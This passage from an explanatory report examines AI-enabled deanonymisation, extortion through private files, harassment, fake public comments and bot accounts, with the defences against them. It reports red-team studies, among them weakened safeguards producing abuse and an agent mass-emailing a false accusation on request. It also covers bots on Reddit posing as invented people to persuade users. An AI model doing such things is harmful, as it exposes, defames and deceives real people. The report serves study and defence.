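Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the interviewee. After software masked names and places, the usual way of anonymising text, at least one configuration could still identify the interviewee in 85.3% of them. Instructing the models to protect the interviewee's privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

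Models have quickly become better at identifying people from interviews. On the same 143 interviews, with no defence applied, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest setting. These figures do not apply to the general population, because everyone in the test had a public presence online.

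Besides posts, an attacker can use phone location records, which data brokers sell without the owners' names. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of such records around their real home and work addresses. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out the addresses from the records and searched directories, public registers and employers' websites. They correctly named 18 of the 43 people and misidentified one. The researchers had judged that only 25 could be identified from public sources.

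Each attempt took 17 minutes without supervision and cost $2.24, not counting the price of the location data. A comparable study in 2007 named about 5% of its subjects. The Swiss agents could use a national register that shows how many homes are in each building, and agents in a country without one might do worse. A harasser who succeeded would get the victim's home address and daily movements along with the name.

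### Searching private files for secrets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do after breaking into someone's computer. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, demand much the same from everyone because they don't have time to read a million people's files. A language model could read them all and look for whatever each owner would pay most to keep secret. Such attacks could reach as many people as Herley's scalable attacks and still be tailored to each victim, like his targeted ones.

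The researchers used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public after it collapsed. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. For one options trader, it inferred who his wife was from domestic messages and that he was having an affair with a colleague from flirtatious ones, without needing any single email to state either fact.

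Processing all the emails this way cost several thousand dollars. If a person needed ten seconds for each email, reading them all would take about 1,390 hours and cost roughly $10,000 at the US minimum wage. On that assumption, the model saved far more time than money. But prices were falling quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the emails and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

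Models were already affordable for finding simpler secrets. Conventional scanning software searched the emails for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600, with precision above 95%, and the cheapest suitable models cost about $60 to $100. In another test, models searched 540 photographs that one of the researchers had taken in 2024 and found relatives' birth dates and addresses, as well as medical information on a scanned invoice.

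The experiment gives little evidence of how profitable such extortion would be, because the researchers blackmailed nobody and could not know who would have paid. They also did not count how many damaging secrets the model missed. They considered only attackers who want money, but a vengeful former partner who knows the victim's password could run the same search and would not need the victim to pay.

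### Whether models will write or spread abuse

A model that makes research easy is less useful to a harasser if it refuses to write the messages. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one model play a harasser and another the victim in conversations of up to ten turns. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both much less capable than the models of late 2026.

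Before the researchers tried to weaken the models' safeguards, Llama produced harassment in 64% of conversations and Gemini in 39%. Afterwards, the highest rates were 97% for Llama and nearly 100% for Gemini. Most of the abuse was insults and angry outbursts. Sexual harassment appeared in fewer than 5% of conversations under any condition, perhaps because developers have worked harder to prevent it.

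A model saves a harasser little effort on a single insult, but more when it keeps a hostile conversation going for days. The unaltered Llama did not sustain abuse well, with insults in 41% of its first turns but only 13% of its fifth turns. With weakened safeguards, it generally became more abusive as the conversation went on.

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 more recent leading models and found that every one still produced harmful material in all 15 categories examined, including harassment and defamation.

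In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to make them misbehave. One researcher posed as the owner of Ash, an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. She told it that someone named "Haman Harasha" was threatening violence and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation did not concern a real person.

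Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list and to others, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researcher about it. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, but its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied ordering an attack, this researcher gave an explicit order, but she did not have to write up the accusation, choose the recipients or send the emails.

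Ash repeatedly refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the same researcher described this as a harmless exercise. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice by letting many people give instructions to the same agent. The case shows that an agent can spread a false accusation on request, but not how many requests this would take on average.

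### Labour and computing costs recalculated

In the invented example at the start, an agent's research and writing cost $3 per target. The experiments provide better figures for the research. The last column below divides the computing cost by the success rate, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts.

| People to identify | Computing cost per attempt | Correctly named | Cost per correct name |
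|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | $1–$4 | 226 of 338 | $1.50–$6 |
| Reddit users discussing careers | $1–$4 | 9 of 36 | $4–$16 |
| Swiss volunteers, from phone locations | $2.24 | 18 of 43 | $5.35 |

None of these studies timed a person doing the same work. Thees and colleagues quote an earlier finding that models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human investigators, but that finding was about guessing facts such as income and location from short texts. It is safer to calculate how fast a person would have to work to compete on cost. At the federal minimum wage, $4 pays for 33 minutes of work, so an agent is cheaper than anyone who needs longer than that per attempt.

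The next table repeats the example for 1,000 correctly identified targets, again assuming five hours per target by hand and ten hours to set up the agent. It also generously assumes that a person working by hand never fails. The agent's computing costs are the lowest and highest in the table above. They exclude writing because it costs so little. Carlini and colleagues paid at most $15 to have a model analyse 680 recordings and write a few hundred words about each, or about two cents per recording.

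| 1,000 correctly identified targets | By hand | Agent, lowest cost | Agent, highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Labour | $36,250 | $72.50 | $72.50 |
| Computing | $0 | $1,500 | $16,000 |
| Total | $36,250 | $1,572.50 | $16,072.50 |

The agent costs between 4% and 44% as much as the person. The original estimate of a twelfth, or about 8%, falls within this range, but at 44% the saving is much smaller than people usually have in mind when they call such attacks nearly free. The agent saves a great deal of human time in both cases.

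However, ten hours may be too few, because the agents that Shapira and colleagues used needed frequent instructions. One needed several days of adjustments before it could answer its email without replying repeatedly to the same messages. A careful attacker would also check the names, though one who does not mind harming the wrong people could skip this. At 90% precision, 1,000 correct names come with about 111 wrong ones, and checking all 1,111 for ten minutes each would take about 185 hours.

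The averages also don't show a difference between attackers. Someone who wants any 1,000 victims can start with 4,000 Reddit users and ignore the 3,000 whom the agent fails to name. A stalker looking for one particular person cannot do this, and paying for more attempts may not help if that person has posted little.

### Accounts, audiences, punishment and harm

The earlier example also included a guess of $20 per target for accounts, audience and expected punishment. If that guess is right, the agent reduces the total cost of an attack by 36% to 62%. None of the experiments measured these three costs, though a few details are relevant to them.

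Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to open their own email accounts, but the agents needed considerable human help. Ash was willing to post its accusation on Moltbook, but the suspension there prevented it. Ash's emails went to people who already knew the agent or its owner, and strangers might have ignored them or treated them as spam.

The researchers had no reason to hide, so their costs do not include the expense of avoiding detection. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies hosting models could reliably spot deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

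The experiments also do not measure harm to victims. The Swiss participants had consented, Llama and Gemini insulted other models rather than people, and nobody threatened the Hacker News users after identifying them. The nearest evidence is a phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, in which agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets and wrote personalised emails. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as those in emails written by human experts. That suggests automated research can make a message more convincing, but clicking a link is a poor measure of distress. Harassing people without their consent for an experiment would be unethical, so evidence about harm will have to come from surveys and real cases.

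## AI-assisted comments to California air regulators

Someone who can pose as many people can use those identities to try to sway a public body, as well as to harass one victim. A consultation on a new rule is a convenient place to do this because a US agency that proposes a rule generally has to accept comments from anybody, whereas state propagandists often struggled to find readers.

### Why officials count comments

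Officials running a consultation are formally supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. In practice they also take a large number of comments as a sign of strong public feeling, because each one took somebody time. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the system requires "some friction, some effort" from people who want to show their opinion. He asks how a politician can know what really matters to the public if AI removes that effort.

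Suppose M people know about a proposal. Each feels strongly enough to give up v minutes to comment on it, and commenting takes c minutes. The number of comments is then

N = M × P(v > c)

where P(v > c) is the share of those people who care enough to bother. Of 100,000 people who know about a proposal, perhaps 200 would spend an hour on a letter and 5,000 would click a button. Both totals would be honest. But an official who is used to letters, and who sees only the total, would conclude that 25 times as many people were angry.

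The effort people put into commenting was never a fair measure of how much they cared, because some people have less time to spare than others. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that online commenting brought in people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. Many of them may have cared just as much when commenting meant attending a meeting.

### The South Coast emails

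The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would set targets for heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charge manufacturers a fee on gas appliances. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths.

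The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. An agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. On 6 June 2025 the board voted 7–5 against the rules but did not abandon them entirely. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes the decision as a vote to consider more alternatives.

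The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software and outreach for lobbying campaigns and advertises itself as "AI-powered". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign or how much it cost.

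Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink gives CiviClick much of the credit in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, but both he and the company had an interest in making their work look decisive. The board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a US Attorney had threatened a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided it, but nobody has shown that they did.

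CiviClick says the emails were genuine. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says in the same article that it contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, which he calls "grueling work". That implies a response rate of about 4%, which is not absurd for an action that takes little effort and concerns household bills. Klink says there were two rounds, because the agency amended the rules halfway through, and that the second produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total was 20,000, the rounds produced roughly 5,000 and 15,000. He also says CiviClick guaranteed its results in advance. Such a guarantee gives a contractor a motive to fill any shortfall with fake emails, though it does not prove fraud.

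### What five replies can show

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff became suspicious for several reasons. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address, which could be innocent because advocacy platforms often send messages on behalf of their users.

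Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the emails were forged, or about 12,000. But five replies are far too few for this, even if they came from a perfectly random sample. The standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) finds the lowest and highest true rates that are compatible with the result. If the true rate of unauthorised emails were p, the chance of exactly k denials in five replies would be

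P(k) = C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of five. The lower limit is the p at which three or more denials would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 15%. The upper limit is the p at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 95%. Of 20,000 emails, anything from about 2,900 to 18,900 could therefore have been unauthorised.

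That range still assumes that the people who replied were typical, and there is little reason to think so. Someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to answer than someone who clicked a button months ago, but a victim might also take an unexpected email from a government cybersecurity team for a scam and delete it. The unauthorised share of the 172 emails could be anywhere from 1.7% (3 emails), if all 167 people who stayed silent had authorised theirs, to 98.8% (170 emails), if none of them had. If staff picked the emails that looked most suspicious, even these limits can't be applied to the other emails.

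Someone who denied sending an email may have agreed to it after clicking on an advertisement and then forgotten. The check also could not detect people who did not exist, because they would never reply. If the three people remembered correctly, at least three emails went out without their supposed authors' knowledge. The agency said the replies did not allow a definitive conclusion.

*SB 1159* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and public comments, quotes a letter in which associations of California cities and counties were less careful. They wrote that "many" people had disowned the emails, and that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails".

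### AI wording, missing consent and invented people

Whether anyone used AI on the South Coast emails is in dispute. Clevinger denied it to the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Futurism quotes a CiviClick advertisement for an automatic message generator with "auto-randomizing" wording. Offering these tools does not prove that the company used them here, but a company accused of forgery has an obvious reason to deny using them.

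Reports about "AI-generated comments" often conflate three acts. A real person can honestly use AI to word an opinion they hold and want to send. A campaign may send messages in real people's names without their consent, which requires only a list of names, or it may invent the people. Neither impersonating people nor inventing them requires AI.

A British service called Objector uses AI to write letters for people who do object to a planning application. It also searches the application for grounds for objection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a couple in Kent designed it after estimating that they had spent hundreds of hours on one planning dispute. Although the objections are real, the letters may still overwhelm planning officers.

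The best evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area is of emails sent in people's names without their consent. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the business group the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to send emails to board members of the regional air regulator. The emails called for studies of the economic effects of the regulator's rules, although the law already required such studies. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, according to *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a Sierra Club press release on CleanTechnica. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not sent the emails in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said it felt "like someone is cyberhacking me".

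Ten of 85 is about 12%, which is a minimum for those 85 emails because other people may also have known nothing about theirs. The Bay Area evidence is therefore stronger than South Coast's, although the Bay Area campaign was much smaller. That campaign may not have used AI. The Los Angeles Times corrected Nichols's *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, an opinion article by a former chair of the state's air board, because it said that the coalition had used AI. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign did not use any.

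Using someone's name like this deceives the regulator and is also a mild attack on that person's reputation. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had supposedly written through CiviClick in favour of a gas pipeline, but the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. A politician who does not reply to such a message may go on believing that the person named in it supports the pipeline.

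### Fake comments before language models

Flooding a public consultation with comments does not require a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General's office investigated for several years and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

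More than 8.5 million of these came from a campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, often with offers such as gift cards, but the firms used people's names without their consent. It cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment, which buys four minutes of work at the federal minimum wage. At that price, 20,000 comments would cost about $10,000.

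About 9.3 million other fake comments supported net neutrality and used fictitious identities. One 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of them, about 43% of all the fake comments, using an automated script that filled in made-up names and addresses. This was a scalable attack in Herley's sense because each comment cost the student almost nothing.

| Case | AI wording | Real names without consent | Invented people |
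|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | CiviClick offers it but denies using it here | Three people denied writing | None reported |
| Bay Area | Speak4 advertises it; its client denies using it | At least ten people denied writing | None reported |
| Net neutrality | None; templates and scripts | Over 8.5 million comments | About 9.3 million comments |

Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million in penalties, slightly more than the whole campaign cost. The broadband companies paid none, because the Attorney General's office found no evidence that they knew about the fraud. A client who hires a contractor to find supporters and does not ask how it found them is less likely to be punished than the contractor.

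The weakness of the old forgeries was repetition. An agency can compare two comments by breaking each into short runs of words and calculating

similarity = runs in both comments ÷ runs in either comment

Identical form letters have a similarity score of 1, and letters written independently score close to 0. Some of the 2017 forgers tried to evade such comparisons with templates. A template with ten gaps and four possible phrases for each gap can produce 4¹⁰ versions, or just over a million. But the versions share sentence structures and stock phrases, and the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million such comments that year by grouping similar texts.

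A language model can give each letter its own argument, tone and family circumstances. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, demonstrated this in 2019 in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. Idaho had applied to the federal government to impose a work requirement on people receiving Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Weiss adapted GPT-2, a model far weaker than any in use now, to write comments on the application. A program submitted 1,001 of them, more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People who tried to tell the generated comments from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

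Language models therefore did little to make sending comments in bulk easier, because it was already easy, but they removed a way of noticing that thousands of comments had one source. This matters even when every sender has consented. An official who receives the same letter from 20,000 people can see that it is a campaign with 20,000 supporters, but if software rewords the letter for each sender, each of them seems to have decided to write independently. This is a form of astroturfing, even though the names are real. Clevinger presents something close to this as a selling point, contrasting the company's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters on other platforms.

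South Coast staff looked at metadata as well as language, so varying the wording of the messages did not hide their shared sending address. To avoid that mistake, a forger would have to obtain thousands of separate email accounts.

### California's response

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. Groups that had supported the South Coast rules built a searchable website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can look themselves up and report comments they did not authorise. The site names the firm Swing Strategies as another major source of bulk comments, and says that residents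 "may or may not" have agreed to them. The site should help individual victims, but it cannot show what share of comments were forged either, because people who did write their comments have little reason to report anything.

Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September. Under the law, AI systems do not count as members of the public for the state's rules on consultations, open meetings and public records. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person has contacted a government agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lets people use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation".

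This separates honest help with wording from impersonation, which many reports did not do. But the ban applies only when AI is used, though comments can be forged without it. The law defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives" how to produce its output. The student's 2017 script probably would not qualify, and neither would a mail merge. If CiviClick is telling the truth about not using AI, the new ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails, even if all of them had been forged. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws about fraud and identity theft. The section containing the ban also sets no penalty of its own.

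The law lets agencies check comments with the detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. The Assembly committee describes that requirement as covering images, audio and video, but most comments are text. Even a perfect text detector would flag an honest letter that a disabled resident wrote with AI and miss a forgery that someone had typed. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated. Those systems would have the same fault.

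Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have to question people about whether they had used AI, or could ignore an unwelcome request by declaring that a machine had sent it. The committee's analyst was unsure what the bill would achieve, because no California agency was treating AI systems as people.

### Confirming, reading and sampling

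South Coast is considering a secure portal for comments and a check that each one comes from a human. The simplest such check is a confirmation link. The agency emails it to the address on the comment and ignores the comment until someone clicks it. This would stop a campaign that takes real names and email addresses from a marketing list, because the links would go to the real owners. Someone could still attach real names to newly created addresses, or invent both the people and the addresses, but they would have to acquire and manage thousands of accounts.

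An emailed link excludes people who have no email or rarely read it. Asking for a postcode, as Hickler suggests, is less burdensome, but marketing lists usually include postcodes. Identity document checks would be much harder to defeat but would exclude many more people, including those without documents and those who fear how the government might use their details. They would also conflict with the right, which Oakland Privacy points out, to comment to local bodies in California under an alias. A personhood credential might ease that conflict, but an air regulator would also want to know whether the commenter lives in its district.

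South Coast could avoid excluding anyone by writing to every person named on a comment and asking them to reply only if they had not sent it. Each comment would count unless the person named on it objected. This would have cost very little for 20,000 emails and would have reached 100 times as many people as the check did. It would still miss comments sent under invented names, unless the emails to those addresses bounced.

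Another approach is to weigh the reasons given and ignore the number of comments. If staff group the comments by argument and answer each argument once, 20,000 emails about the cost of a heat pump have the same weight as one good email about it. Forgers then gain nothing from volume. But this approach disadvantages people who have no technical argument and only want to say that they cannot afford a new heater, and people who lack the time or education to write persuasively. AI would help these people, which is a good reason not to ban it, but it would also help a campaign produce hundreds of plausible objections that staff would have to examine. An agency also cannot easily stop its board from counting comments. South Coast's board includes county supervisors and city councillors, who have to win elections.

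Sampling could serve two purposes. As an audit, the agency would draw comments at random and pursue the named authors by phone and post as well as email. To estimate the share of forgeries to within five percentage points, it would need about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

replies. At the response rate of the South Coast check, it would have to contact more than 13,000 people to get them, and the silent majority could still differ from those who answered. It would do better to pick 400 people and spend staff time on reaching nearly all of them. This would exclude nobody from commenting, provided the agency did not discard comments merely because it could not reach the author.

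The agency could also measure opinion by surveying a random sample of residents instead of counting the comments it receives. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a campaign cannot affect who is sampled by sending more emails. But a survey gives little weight to small groups with a lot at stake. If 10,000 of the district's 17 million residents installed gas heaters for a living, a sample of 1,000 would on average include fewer than one of them. Installers and people with unusually severe asthma would still need a way to submit comments.

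## Online communities and the barrier of having an account

Unlike a US regulator, an online community can decide who may speak. Most require some effort first. To register, a newcomer must choose a name and confirm an email address. Some forums hold back posts from accounts only a few days old. Others require a reputation, usually points that members award for useful posts, before someone may vote or edit. Chat rooms can turn on a slow mode that makes each person wait between messages.

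Volunteer moderators do much of the enforcement, and their main sanction is a ban. Bans rely on the banned person having to start again, so they only hurt someone whose account took work to build. Suppose an account needs b hours of work before it can post freely, and a moderator bans it after k attacks. The attacker then spends b/k hours building accounts for each attack. If b is ten hours and the ban comes after the second attack, the attacker spends five hours per attack. If an account needs only a one-minute registration and the ban still comes after the second attack, the attacker spends thirty seconds per attack.

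Agents reduce b, but by different amounts for different barriers. Building a reputation used to take work because someone had to write useful posts, and an agent can now write them. Account age never took much work, since anyone who planned ahead could open a hundred accounts in an afternoon and leave them for a month, or buy aged accounts. A waiting period still helps against people with weak motives, such as an angry customer who may not care a week later, but it does little against a patient attacker.

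### Wikis that began to require accounts

The best evidence on registration comes from *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020). Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis (websites that their readers can edit) hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. Many covered games, television programmes and other fan subjects. All of them had allowed editing without an account before they began requiring one, at various dates up to 2012. The change was sudden, and a search of a tenth of the wikis found no advance announcements, so Hill and Shaw could compare each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before and after, allowing for whether it was already growing or declining.

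They counted an edit as bad if another editor later reversed it completely.

| Edits per week on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reversed | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Never reversed | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The typical wiki avoided 34 bad edits a week and lost 208 good ones, about six good edits lost for each bad one avoided. A stricter measure of quality, which counts how many words survive through later versions of a page, fell by 44%. People who already had accounts also edited less, although the rule did not change what they had to do. Hill and Shaw think that contributions from passers-by, even poor ones, prompt regular editors to improve a page.

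Few of the people who had been editing without accounts seem to have registered. New accounts rose by 22% on average, but this result disappears in some versions of the analysis, and more wikis had a fall in new accounts than a rise.

The wikis had chosen to require accounts, perhaps because they had unusual trouble with vandals, and the study had no comparison group of similar wikis that kept open editing. Hill and Shaw still conclude that most communities should let people contribute without registering. Wikipedia does, although by one estimate unregistered editors commit 97% of its vandalism. It can allow this because software automatically removes much of the damage.

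This advice depends on damage being easy to repair. Restoring a wiki page takes one click, so vandalism is an exception to Brandolini's law. Hill and Shaw accept that the trade could be worthwhile if each bad act did great harm, and some harassment does. If an edit publishes a woman's home address, reverting it does not make readers forget the address, and preventing that edit is surely worth more than six punctuation fixes.

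An account requirement stopped vandals in 2012 because they would not take the trouble to fill in a form, but an AI agent can now fill it in for them. If the same rule now deterred only a tenth of bad edits but discouraged as many honest people as before, the typical wiki would lose 208 good edits a week to prevent about four bad ones.

### Restricted chat and hate raids

On the livestreaming site Twitch, viewers type messages in a chat beside a live video. Besides slow mode, a channel's moderators can limit the chat to people who follow the channel or to subscribers, who pay about $5 a month (Twitch, *Moderation and safety*). For *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*, Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017) collected about 21 million messages from some 600 channels in March 2016. They compared the twenty messages before each change of mode with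 the twenty after it.

Spam in Twitch chats fell by 14% after moderators turned on slow mode and by 23% after they limited the chat to subscribers. Neither mode had a detectable effect on how often people asked questions or sent smiling faces. The true effect on spam may be smaller, because moderators are most likely to restrict a chat when spam is at its worst, and some of it would have died down anyway. "Spam" also included messages full of capitals, symbols or emotes, which are annoying but not usually abusive.

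Bans also appeared to discourage other viewers from spamming. Over the ten messages after a spam message, spam rose by 47% if the message was left up, but by only 13% if its sender was banned. This effect depends on people seeing the ban and being deterred by it, and a program that posts from fifty accounts need not react when one of them is banned.

Slow mode is also weak against such a program because it limits each account separately. In 2021 attackers used many accounts for "hate raids", which fill a streamer's chat with hateful messages within seconds. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, monitored 9,664 popular channels for two weeks that September and found 60 raids. The median raid involved 32 accounts, and the largest involved 222. About four-fifths of the accounts sent only one message in a raid, so making them wait before sending a second would not have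 affected them.

Most of the raids were over in less than 16 seconds. Twitch quickly disabled the accounts, and when Han and colleagues looked up the ages of more than 1,500 of them, Twitch returned information for only 33. But the attackers had generally finished with an account before Twitch disabled it, and creating another could require only a new email address.

The raiders did not need language models either. Nearly all the raids included racist abuse of Black people, whoever the streamer was, and raids on different channels reused the same text. The raiders may have found some targets through labels that Twitch introduced to help viewers find streamers from particular groups. About 13.5% of the raided channels used an LGBTQ+ label, compared with 2.4% of the others. A language model could have added insults tailored to each streamer, but would not have made these raids much easier to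 carry out.

Volunteers also automated the defence. A developer called Sery wrote a program that checked people in a chat against shared lists of known raiders and later also checked the age of their accounts. Streamers added it to more than 55,000 channels in two months. Others set up a "panic button" that cleared the chat and closed it to everyone except subscribers. Twitch introduced a similar tool in November 2022, more than a year after the raids. A panic button stops a raid, but it also silences viewers who have not paid for a subscription, much as the account rule drove honest editors away from the wikis.

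Charging for access excludes throwaway accounts better than it excludes abusive people. *Virtual Stars, Real Fans* (2025), a study of streamers who appear as animated characters, found that paying members were more likely than other viewers to send messages classed as toxic, and that they tended to send more of them after paying. Some of these messages were flirtatious jokes, such as asking the character to step on the sender, so the finding overstates the hostility, but committed fans can still be a persistent nuisance.

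### Digg's two months in public

Digg is a link-sharing site that Kevin Rose founded in 2004. Users voted on one another's links, and the votes decided which ones everybody saw. It had about 40 million monthly visitors at its peak but later lost out to Reddit, a similar site. In 2025 Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back. They knew that false accounts would be a problem. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, they planned to combine several signs that a member was genuine, and perhaps make people prove they owned a product before posting in a community about it.

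The new Digg opened to the public in January 2026 and closed on 13 March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but this was not enough. Mezzell wrote that a community platform loses its foundation when it can't trust its votes and comments.

False votes are harder to deal with than false comments because a vote has no wording for a moderator to judge. Suppose 60 members vote for a post and 40 against it, giving it a score of +20. Someone with 50 accounts can push the score down to −30, and the post sinks out of sight. The same accounts can then vote on other posts, so this is a scalable attack in Herley's sense. A harasser could use it to bury everything a person writes, including their reply to an accusation, and to lift the accusation to the top of the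 page.

New sites are especially vulnerable because they have few voters. If 6,000 members had voted for the post and 4,000 against, the same 50 accounts would hardly have changed its position. Digg had to attract enough honest voters to outnumber the false accounts, whose votes gave those people a reason to leave.

Bots were probably not the only cause of the closure. Singh, reporting for Reuters, writes that Digg had also failed to find product-market fit (too few people wanted what it offered). Mezzell admitted that the company had underestimated the "gravitational pull of existing platforms", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026). A struggling company also has a reason to blame outsiders. Digg has not said how many votes were false, or how many of the banned accounts used language models rather than simple scripts, which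 can vote just as well.

The first attackers wanted to raise their own pages in search results, not to harass anyone. They sought links from Digg because Google still gave those links weight. Digg is therefore good evidence that someone with a commercial motive can open accounts faster than a small company can close them. It is only indirect evidence about harassment, since nobody seems to have reported that the accounts attacked individuals.

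Before January, Digg ran a paid early version. It cost $5, according to commenters on sdinfoserv's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot. The fee may have kept spammers out, or the site may not have been worth spamming because it had so few readers. Commenters also recommended older barriers. One praised the forum Something Awful for charging $10 to join. Another described Lobsters, where newcomers need an invitation from a member, and inviting someone disruptive reflects badly on that member.

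Digg kept a small team, and Rose returned full-time in April. In May it relaunched as an AI news aggregator, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose wrote that other subjects would follow, as Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?* reports.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich replied to these posts with comments written by language models. Unlike Digg's staff, who knew that bots were on their site, the forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, as Ho (2025) reports.

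The bots posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how they claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. They also tailored their arguments to what each person had written on Reddit, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

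The moderators had little to notice. The 1,700 comments posted over four months averaged about 14 a day. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, the researchers reported creating 13 accounts, which would mean roughly one comment per account per day, though other reports mention dozens of accounts. Either way, each account posted no more than an ordinary enthusiast would. The comments were on topic, differed from one another and followed the forum's customs well enough to persuade people. Moderators are also unlikely to ask someone who says she survived an assault to prove it.

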